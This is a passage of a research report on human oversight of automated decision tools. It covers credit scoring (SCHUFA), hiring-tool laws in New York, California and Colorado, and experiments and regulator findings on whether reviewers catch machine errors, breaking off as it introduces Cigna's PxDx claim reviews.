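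The timing suggests that the rulings were not the only cause. BIIA, a business information association, carries a report that SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began to open up its methods shortly after taking office about five years earlier, which would be well before the CJEU ruled in 2023. SCHUFA's customers could test the new score from April 2025, two months after the CJEU set out what a proper explanation requires. SCHUFA had presumably done most of the design work by then.

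The rulings did not require this particular design either. SCHUFA could have kept its 250 pieces of data and told each person which ones had hurt their score most. Huertas advises lenders to examine more closely other credit agencies that have not made comparable reforms, although the same EU law applies to them. Most plausibly, the 2023 ruling forced SCHUFA to give some kind of explanation, while its management and years of public criticism influenced the choice of a score that people could calculate themselves.

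Even after the redesign, whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to SCHUFA depends on how lenders use the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* notes that this is a question for national courts. For example, a lender that automatically refuses everyone below 500 points relies on the score just as heavily when all twelve criteria are public.

### What the new score asks of lenders

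Lenders first have to adopt the new score, and most had not done so at launch. About 25% of companies had switched from SCHUFA's older industry scores, including eight of its 100 largest customers, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so SCHUFA will keep the old scores available until the end of 2028.

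SCHUFA advertises that individuals and companies now see the same score, but this is true only for companies that have switched to the new score. Other companies may still refuse an applicant based on an older score she can't see, even if she finds nothing wrong with her new score in SCHUFA's free app.

Huertas also reminds lenders that they have their own duties under Article 22 if they rely heavily on the score. He recommends that whoever reviews a contested refusal look beyond the score to the underlying data and the applicant's own account, and have the authority to approve applicants the system refused. He derives these duties from the GDPR, not from any condition SCHUFA attaches to its product.

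### New York lets employers judge whether the law applies

A company can also respond to a rule by describing its tool, or its use of the tool, in a way that puts it outside the rule. New York City's Local Law 144 makes this fairly easy because it covers only hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check every year how the tool's results differ by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

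The law doesn't require a human reviewer, but an employer can avoid the audit by giving a human's judgment enough weight. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, sets out the city's test. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion someone reached another way. Two employers using the same tool can therefore have different duties. An employer that gives the score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's assessment 40% needs an audit, but one that gives each 50% apparently does not.

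The second employer's position is weaker than it looks. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that the law applies to screening as well as to final hiring decisions. If the recruiter reads only the 60 highest-scoring applications out of 600, the other 540 were screened out on score alone, whatever weights the employer wrote down. But an outsider can't see which applications the recruiter read.

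For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which does not by itself exempt them from the law.

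These figures do not show that most employers broke the law or relabelled their tools. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. When each employer decides whether the law covers it, a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law or that it had no duty to publish one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's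 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a less authoritative source, reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. The city was therefore unlikely to check an employer's claim that its tool was advisory.

DCWP holds employers, not vendors, responsible for the audit. It also excludes tools that search a CV database or invite people to apply, because those people are not yet applicants. HiredScore's grades for applicants could require an audit, depending on how the employer uses them, but its Fetch feature, which finds promising people among past applicants, usually would not. People whom Fetch overlooks are not invited to apply, so they have no rejection to question.

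### California and Colorado draw the line differently

California's definition of human involvement is harder to meet by relabelling a product. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses a tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

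A recruiter who rejects 200 applicants graded D in bulk would fail this test, even if the employer's policy described the grades as advisory. California's final rules are narrower than the agency's earlier draft, which covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. The final rules don't cover a tool that strongly influences a decision, as long as a competent person actually analyses the case.

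Colorado may give vendors a new reason to change their labels. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a law to replace the state's 2024 act on algorithmic bias (Bloomberg Government, *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions*). In August the attorney general proposed detailed rules, with a hearing on 26 October and a start date of 1 January 2027 (Ogletree, 2026). The proposal would exclude tools that employers use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review (Fisher Phillips, *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions*).

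| Place | When a tool falls outside the rule | How an employer or vendor could respond |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The score is not the only factor, does not carry the most weight and does not overrule another conclusion | State that a recruiter's judgment counts for at least as much as the score |
| California | A person who understands the output analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Train recruiters, show the evidence behind each score and allow time to read |
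| Colorado (proposed) | The employer uses the tool solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review | Remove the grade and sell the product as a summary |

A vendor could try to use the Colorado exclusion by deleting the letter grades and keeping a list of which qualifications each applicant meets. If the list still put the best matches at the top, recruiters might treat it much as they treated the grades. Colorado's proposal would partly address this by presuming that a tool influenced a decision if, among other conditions, the employer used it to screen what the decision-maker saw and the outcome matched the tool's output. Fisher Phillips thinks the presumption would catch a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list.

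The EU AI Act makes this tactic less effective, because it classifies a hiring tool by its intended purpose, whether or not a human reviews the output. *Null Compliance* recommends that New York's law similarly cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking. The study acknowledges that the present test may encourage some employers to rely less on scores, and that they would lose this incentive if the law covered them anyway.

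### Passing responsibility to the customer

The label "decision support" was already standard when the ICO audited developers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the developers had designed all the audited tools only to support human recruiters. The ICO did not object to the label, but it advised developers to record the intended use in their contracts, marketing and training, and to prevent recruiters from rejecting people on a score alone. A developer that only records the intended use can cite that record in its own defence, but its customers can still reject people on a score alone.

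Contracts can also shift responsibility. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which follows a controller's instructions and has fewer duties. The ICO found that several developers had wrongly called themselves processors and that some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the employers. Their contracts were often vague, and the ICO thought some were deliberately broad.

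One developer ran a search tool that suggested candidates from a large database. It did not check the suggestions itself and relied on recruiters for human review, but it had not told them that they were expected to report bad suggestions and gave them no way to do so.

Some other developers, whose tools graded each part of a written application, reviewed the grades that recruiters had changed to look for trends in the tools' mistakes. This is more useful than only providing an override control, because the developer can then correct the tool for every employer, including those whose recruiters never noticed the mistake.

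The ICO made 296 recommendations. Developers accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. But the developers had volunteered for these audits, so they may have been more careful than the rest of the market.

### Did oversight rules cause these changes?

The ICO's audits show that grades, decision-support labels and the monitoring of recruiters' corrections all existed before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The Act's binding duties therefore cannot have prompted these features, although some vendors may have prepared early, as the EU had been working on the law since 2021. The GDPR is a more plausible influence because it had applied since 2018. Testing this would require product manuals from before 2018 or dated versions of the same vendor's contracts.

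A comparison between markets would be more convincing. If a vendor offered override controls in Europe and not in countries without such rules, the law would be the obvious explanation. In the nearest example, from *Null Compliance*, one company reported that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of Local Law 144. The law apparently led that company to withdraw the tool instead of adding a review feature, and one survey answer is weak evidence about other companies.

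Workday's manual, by contrast, suggests that the grade explanations were not built for European law, though the evidence isn't conclusive. Customers can choose which countries HiredScore covers and set a different data retention period for each, but the manual presents the explanations as a general improvement to the product. A vendor that built explanations for European law might still supply them everywhere, because maintaining two versions would cost more.

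New York's law does seem to have led some software vendors to produce bias audits, though it didn't require them to. *Null Compliance* found 19 audits a month after enforcement began, five of them from vendors, most likely because their customers needed audits. This shows that a duty on employers can influence vendors through customer demand, but the vendors produced statistical reports, not a better way to review applicants.

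Vendors may also add explanations and logs because of liability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue a discrimination case against Workday itself, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. A vendor facing such a case has good reason to want a record it can show a court, even if no oversight rule requires one. Liability can also discourage disclosure. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

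Customers have practical reasons to want review features too. A recruiter can work faster if the software highlights the relevant lines of a CV, and a hiring manager will want to know why a colleague changed a grade. The tools also make mistakes and can't grade every applicant. HiredScore gives no grade if it can't read the file or if the employer hasn't supplied a job description, so Workday would need to let people process ungraded applicants even if no law required human oversight.

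The evidence on hiring products is thin. It covers only two vendors, Workday and Cangrade, and their documents show what they sell and how they want buyers to see it, but not what their designers discussed. The evidence on SCHUFA is better because court judgments, the company's own account and the dates of the redesign are all public, but even there the law seems to have been one of several causes. The wording of the rules clearly gives vendors an incentive to relabel their products, but there is little direct evidence that any vendor did so because of the rules. A decision-support label may also accurately describe what the developer intended, so it is hard to tell from the label alone whether the developer was avoiding a rule.

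## Do reviewers with these features catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers catch many errors when they can see the evidence and know enough to judge it themselves. In other experiments, reviewers followed bad advice closely, or overruled so much good advice that they made more errors than the machine. Explanations and cited sources can make people more willing to accept an output, but there is little evidence that they help people reject a wrong one.

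### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the system is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones. Suppose a system errs at rate e, and a reviewer overrides wrong outputs with probability d and right ones with probability f. If each override flips the result, as when the only options are to interview someone or not, the final error rate is:

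e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors the reviewer misses, and the second covers the correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong. The table applies the formula to two invented reviewers, who each check 1,000 outputs from a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of overriding a wrong output (d) | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of overriding a right output (f) | 3% | 0.37% |
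| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Right outputs spoiled, out of 950 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| Override rate | 4.85% | 4.85% |
| Final error rate | 5.85% | 0.85% |

Reviewer A makes the system worse and Reviewer B removes about five-sixths of its errors, but an employer that looked only at the override rate could not tell them apart.

Review reduces errors only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. For a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Reviewer A is only about 13 times as likely. If the vendor cut the system's error rate to 1%, the threshold would rise to 99. A reviewer who reduces errors with a mediocre system could therefore add errors after the vendor improves it, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

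A log of overrides gives the override rate but not d or f, because it doesn't show which outputs were wrong. Researchers can measure d and f if they know the right answers in advance.

### Doctors who improved on a tool, and doctors who did not

In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 knee MRI scans for a ruptured ligament. They read every scan once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

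This comparison shows that the tool helped the clinicians, but the case for human oversight depends on whether the clinicians improved on the tool. They did, according to the experiment's published breakdown of results. The tool was wrong in about 9.1% of readings, and the clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 67% of those. They went wrong in only 0.7% of the readings where the tool was right. Review therefore cut the error rate from 9.1% to 3.6%.

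The clinicians would have caught more of the tool's errors if they had not seen its answer. On the scans it got wrong, they were right 77% of the time when they worked alone. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone adopted the tool's wrong answer, and these cases made up 45.5% of the remaining mistakes. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

The experiment covered only one injury, and the clinicians were not responsible for real patients. The tool misread only about 18 of the 200 scans, so a few unusual images could have greatly affected the result.

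A test with skin diseases is less encouraging. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a tool that uses a language model and cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they would have done better by copying CORA, which, judging by the study's counts, was right 87.5% of the time.

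| | Knee scans | Skin-disease questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' error rate alone | 12.8% | 29.2% |
| Tool's error rate alone (e) | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong outputs that clinicians put right (d) | 67% | 34% |
| Right outputs that clinicians replaced with a wrong answer (f) | 0.7% | 10% |
| Clinicians' error rate with the tool | 3.6% | 17.4% |

The physicians answering skin-disease questions overrode the tool more often than the clinicians reading knee scans, but their review was worse. CORA's score may overstate its ability, however, because the questions came from public collections that could have been in its language model's training data. A dermatologist seeing a patient would also have more information than a written question provides.

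*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials of physicians using language models. The model alone performed strongly in all three, and the later two did not show that physicians working with a model reliably outperformed the model alone. These trials are good evidence about whether doctors should consult a model, but they don't show that a doctor's approval makes the model's output safer.

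Doctors can also reject advice that they should have taken. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted its recommendation in 395 of these cases and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 31.7%. The study still reports a large overall benefit. After seeing the AI's output, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and introduced 46 new ones.

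In a trial in working clinics, a language model raised an alert if it judged that a clinician's notes contained something wrong or harmful. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that an expert panel rated 91.8% of 1,000 such outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these encounters and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4%. A rule that measured oversight by how often people overruled the machine would have counted many wrong decisions as good oversight.

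### Physicians who received wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can study automation bias more directly by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

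These drops are much larger than those in the knee experiment. One reason may be that mammogram ratings describe degrees of suspicion, so a neighbouring category can seem reasonable, while a ligament is more clearly either torn or intact. The researchers also deliberately built the radiologists' trust before the errors began.

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects physicians against wrong advice. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 73.3% for the group that received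 the planted errors and 84.9% for the group that received the unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The trial report attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but the trial's design can't establish that. Physicians who ignored every wrong recommendation would still have scored lower than the other group, because they had no good advice on those three cases. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing useful help. The knee experiment included an unaided round, so its estimate of automation bias is more convincing.

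Twenty hours of training did not enable the physicians to make up for the bad advice. The clinicians in the knee experiment had seen examples of the tool's mistakes beforehand and had been warned not to rely on it completely. Both groups had received roughly the kind of warning or training that might satisfy the AI Act's clause on automation bias, but some of them still followed wrong advice.

### Two hiring experiments with opposite results

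The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs, either alone or with grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" one used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

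*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that participants followed both systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more money in the experiment by always following the AI.

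The advice still affected who was chosen. Participants without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair system showed no gender preference, and those with the generic system tended to favour men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, but the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

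Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than too trusting of them. The professionals overrode the AI very often, but knowing that a system was biased did not make them override it more. The Commission's own summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

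The experiment greatly simplified hiring. Applicants had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and participants saw six facts about each applicant instead of a CV. We also can't tell from the study how many individual recommendations were wrong, because it mainly tested whether choices favoured one group.

Participants in a University of Washington experiment followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed 1,526 screening tasks by 528 people recruited online in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers exclude tasks where the participant wasn't paying attention.

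Without AI advice, participants showed no significant preference between White candidates and the other group. For well-paid jobs, when simulated AI advice favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants chose a White majority 75% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the advice always favoured White candidates, and 9% of the time when it always favoured the other group. Even participants who said the advice was poor could be influenced by it. For well-paid jobs, the most extreme advice against White candidates made these participants 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority, compared with no advice.

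The four main candidates were equally good and each participant could choose only three, so using the AI's advice to break the tie was reasonable in any single task. This result therefore does not show that people will pass over a better candidate because an AI tells them to. The harm appears only across many tasks, and each participant saw only a few.

A recruiter who reads each CV carefully and always picks a qualified person could pass on a tool's bias in the same way, and people might notice only if they checked the totals across all the recruiter's selections.

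Several differences could explain why one group resisted the AI and the other copied it. The European participants were professionals who had stated their preferences before seeing any applicants and were paid according to how well their choices turned out. The American participants were mostly not hiring specialists, worked under time pressure, and had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

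### Do reasons help people reject wrong answers?

The AI Act and the FDA's test for clinical software both favour information that helps people interpret an output. The screen in the European experiment gave professionals such information by showing how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Professionals using the generic system could see a minus sign beside "female", but they followed that system as often as they followed the fair one.

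The medical evidence on explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who received the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats made no statistically significant difference.

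The figures on wrong advice do not support Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the steps helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step argument 30.4% of the time and the plain answer 30.6% of the time. In general, whether the explanation was correct also made little difference to how often radiologists followed the advice. The step-by-step format probably did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often with it, in 80% of cases against 75% for the plain answer. In cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of the steps was no longer significant.

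Radiologists did worst with ranked lists, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was right. This experiment's result is the opposite of what the FDA argued in 2022, that clinicians are more likely to accept a single output than one of several options. The comparison is rough because the formats gave wrong suggestions on partly different cases, and a ranked list with a clear favourite may work differently from an unranked list of treatments. But the result gives vendors no reason to assume that a longer list will make doctors more careful.

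Other studies suggest that explanations offer little protection. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased AI models that read medical images. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased advice lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without an explanation and by about nine with one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased output greatly reduced how much a language model helped less experienced physicians, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore the benefit. *AI Consilium* cites another study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

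Confidence figures should in principle be more useful, since reviewers can use them to decide which outputs to doubt, but the knee tool misled clinicians most often when it showed a confidence of only 25%. It displayed a figure and a matching colour beside each diagnosis, and the researchers had told clinicians that low figures meant unreliable advice. Low-confidence scans are probably the hard ones, where clinicians are also least sure of themselves and most likely to want help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians in which an accuracy rating drawn from three other language models, combined with a traffic light and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy, did raise scores by 7.6 points.

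Cited sources have the clearest benefit and danger. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each source CORA cited supported its answer. The table shows what happened when the physician and CORA initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
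| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The physicians used the citations. When no source seemed to support a wrong answer, nearly all of them kept their own, so checking the sources protected them. But when a source did seem to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small. The physicians also judged for themselves which sources counted as support, so those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to say its sources supported it.

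Overall, the gains outweighed the losses, because CORA's answers were right much more often when a source supported them. A citation is therefore a reasonable signal to trust an answer, but it is a poor safeguard against the remaining errors.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to checking. Physicians had to rate each source before they could continue, whereas a product that only offers links does not require users to open them.

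An explanation seems most likely to expose a mistake when the reviewer can check it against something in view, such as a CV that lists the degree the tool marked as missing. A plausible medical argument is much harder to disprove because the reviewer needs to know what it leaves out. These experiments did not test this distinction directly, but it would explain why explanations can help reviewers in one product and only persuade them in another.

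### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

The best evidence that people can improve on a hiring tool comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can review or skip before searching themselves. The recruiters cannot see candidates' names, photos or gender.

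Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being contacted, and a lower ratio means women had a lower chance.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its highest-ranked candidates) | 0.699 |
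| Recruiters alone, after skipping the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters, choosing from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, searching after they had reviewed the list | 0.876 |
| Both stages together | 0.854 |

Recruiters who reviewed the AI's list made it considerably more gender-balanced, but still slightly less so than the candidates they found on their own. The combined process ended up more balanced only because recruiters ran their own searches afterwards. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the names on a list cannot add the women it left out.

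Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches. This is possible, but recruiters chose which lists to review, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. If they skipped the list more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, that would lower the ratio for recruiters who worked alone. The AI's lists were slightly more balanced for the jobs whose lists recruiters reviewed (0.710) than for all jobs, which suggests that the two sets of jobs differed a little.

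The study measures the balance between women and men, not whether recruiters found the best people. A recruiter could raise the ratio by contacting unsuitable women or ignoring suitable men. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result, but the paper reports that the company's AI was the least balanced option.

### What separates good review from bad

Expertise explains part of the difference. The knee tool misled each specialist 1.6 times on average, and each clinician without specialist training 4.5 times. The less expert group also gained far more from the tool, which raised their accuracy from 79.0% to 95.5%, higher than the tool's accuracy alone. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* also observes that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and suffer most from wrong ones. A hospital that kept such a tool from junior doctors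 to avoid these errors would also lose most of its benefit.

It also matters whether the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the machine. Knee clinicians could look at the scan, and Jobindex recruiters could search the database. Participants in the Washington experiment had the CVs, but these gave them no reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so they relied on the AI's advice. Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's answer is not enough by itself. The dermatology physicians had all written down an answer before they saw CORA's, and many still abandoned a correct one when a source seemed to contradict it.

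In a personnel-selection experiment, *Check the box!* found that the quality of people's decisions also depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output.

Reviewers may not improve much with practice, even if they see the results of their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into those who would respond well to a drug and those who would not. The treatment results showed that the two groups responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this. Most recruiters get even less feedback because they never find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

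The frequency of errors could matter a great deal, and the experiments are a poor guide to products in this respect. The researchers made half of the advice wrong in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the later suggestions wrong in the mammogram study. A physician who notices one obvious mistake in six cases has good reason to distrust the rest. If a product is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer could go for weeks without seeing an error and may stop looking for one. Even a reviewer who stayed just as alert would find it harder to do more good than harm, because there would be many more correct outputs to change by mistake.

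Most of these experiments also showed participants each case and required an answer. They can measure how well people judge an output they examine, but not how often busy reviewers would examine one.

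## What do inspections and operating records show about review at work?

Regulators, journalists and litigants have found workplaces where people approved a machine's output without examining the case, most often when the output was a rejection. Their evidence helps show whether busy reviewers look at a case at all, but it seldom shows how many of those rejections were wrong, because hardly anyone independently decided the same cases again.

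### The ICO's evidence from more than 30 employers

The ICO gathered the evidence for *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers it covers used automated tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career jobs, where CVs give little information. They tended to use the tools early, before anyone met the applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* list tools that score CVs and written answers, game-based tests, and software that predicts personality from how people speak in video interviews.

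Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review applicants' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who advanced to the next stage. Most therefore considered their tools decision support. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants, and in some cases nobody intervened.

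Employers who mistakenly thought they made no automated decisions had not set up the safeguards that UK law requires for such decisions, and their privacy notices did not fully tell applicants that they were making them. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO called a good basis to build on, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have less reason to use those procedures.

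The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions, and that all of them agreed to improve their practices. The ICO also gave employers a deadline to act, according to its *Next steps*. DLA Piper expects many employers to accept that their decisions are automated and add the safeguards, because it is hard to review every candidate meaningfully when there are many applications.

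### Why rejected applicants get the least review

In the ICO's dashboard case, the manager rejects the red applicants after no more than a glance. The manager needs people to interview, and the green files are the quickest place to find them. The manager will notice an unsuitable green applicant when reading the answers or at the interview, but nobody finds out if a rejected red applicant would have been excellent. Because the manager sees almost only how the recommended applicants turn out, the tool can seem reliable even if it misses many good ones.

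One company in the ICO's examples receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Suppose a tool marks 500 applicants green, 1,500 amber and 8,000 red, and the managers read only the green files, which takes 83 hours. (These numbers are invented, apart from the totals.)

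Suppose also that 100 of the green applicants are unsuitable, and the managers reject them all. If 2% of the red scores are wrong, the company has also rejected 160 good applicants unread, more than the number of jobs it had to fill. The override rate is 1% across all applications and 20% among the green ones, which looks like careful review. Only the zero rate among the red ones suggests where the problem is.

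A single hiring process can include both solely automated and human decisions. In a case from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a tool automatically rejects everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest-ranked applicants and reject the others by hand, without considering every application. The ICO counts both groups of rejections as solely automated, but not the final choice after a face-to-face interview.

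The employers in the ICO's study volunteered and may have been more careful than others, or more interested in automation, so the findings can't give a rate for the whole economy. The report doesn't name any employer or tool, so readers can't check its conclusions against a particular product. The ICO also studied processes rather than outcomes, so its findings don't show how many red applicants deserved an interview.

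The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

### What firms say about their own checking

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what its new guidance would cost and achieve, gives much more reassuring figures. Among organisations that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report none.

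The figures come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Of the 3,500 businesses interviewed between February and May 2025, 700 used AI and answered this question. The 84% combines the 67% who reported "significant input or checking" with the 17% who reported "some". Another 10% reported "a little".

These answers can be honest and still consistent with what the ICO found in hiring, because most of the firms were not using AI to make decisions about people. Among those using AI, 85% used it to process or generate text, and the most common current or planned uses were in marketing and administration. Only 26% used or planned to use it in personnel work. One small firm said an employee proofread blog posts that ChatGPT had drafted. That task requires reading each post before it is published, whereas a recruiter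 can reject an applicant without reading anything.

The survey also asked for one answer about the whole firm. The company with 10,000 applicants could truthfully report significant checking because its managers spent 83 hours reading green files, even if they never opened a red one. Because the answer options referred to "input or checking", a firm could also count writing instructions for the software.

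The respondents were responsible for technology and may not have reviewed any outputs themselves. In follow-up interviews, most businesses said that someone always reviewed the outputs, but they usually left this to whoever had used the tool. Only a few had a set procedure. A technology manager at a firm without one would find it hard to know how carefully colleagues checked.

The ICO's assessment also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% of large firms. It notes that many organisations call their systems decision support, and the ICO infers that true automated decision-making is uncommon because many systems keep a human involved. The ICO's own recruitment report gives reason to doubt this, since most employers in it also called their systems decision support and many were probably wrong.

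### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known record of review times comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published internal figures on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which Cigna had used for more than a decade. PxDx is a fixed list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each illness, so it is much simpler than most current AI.

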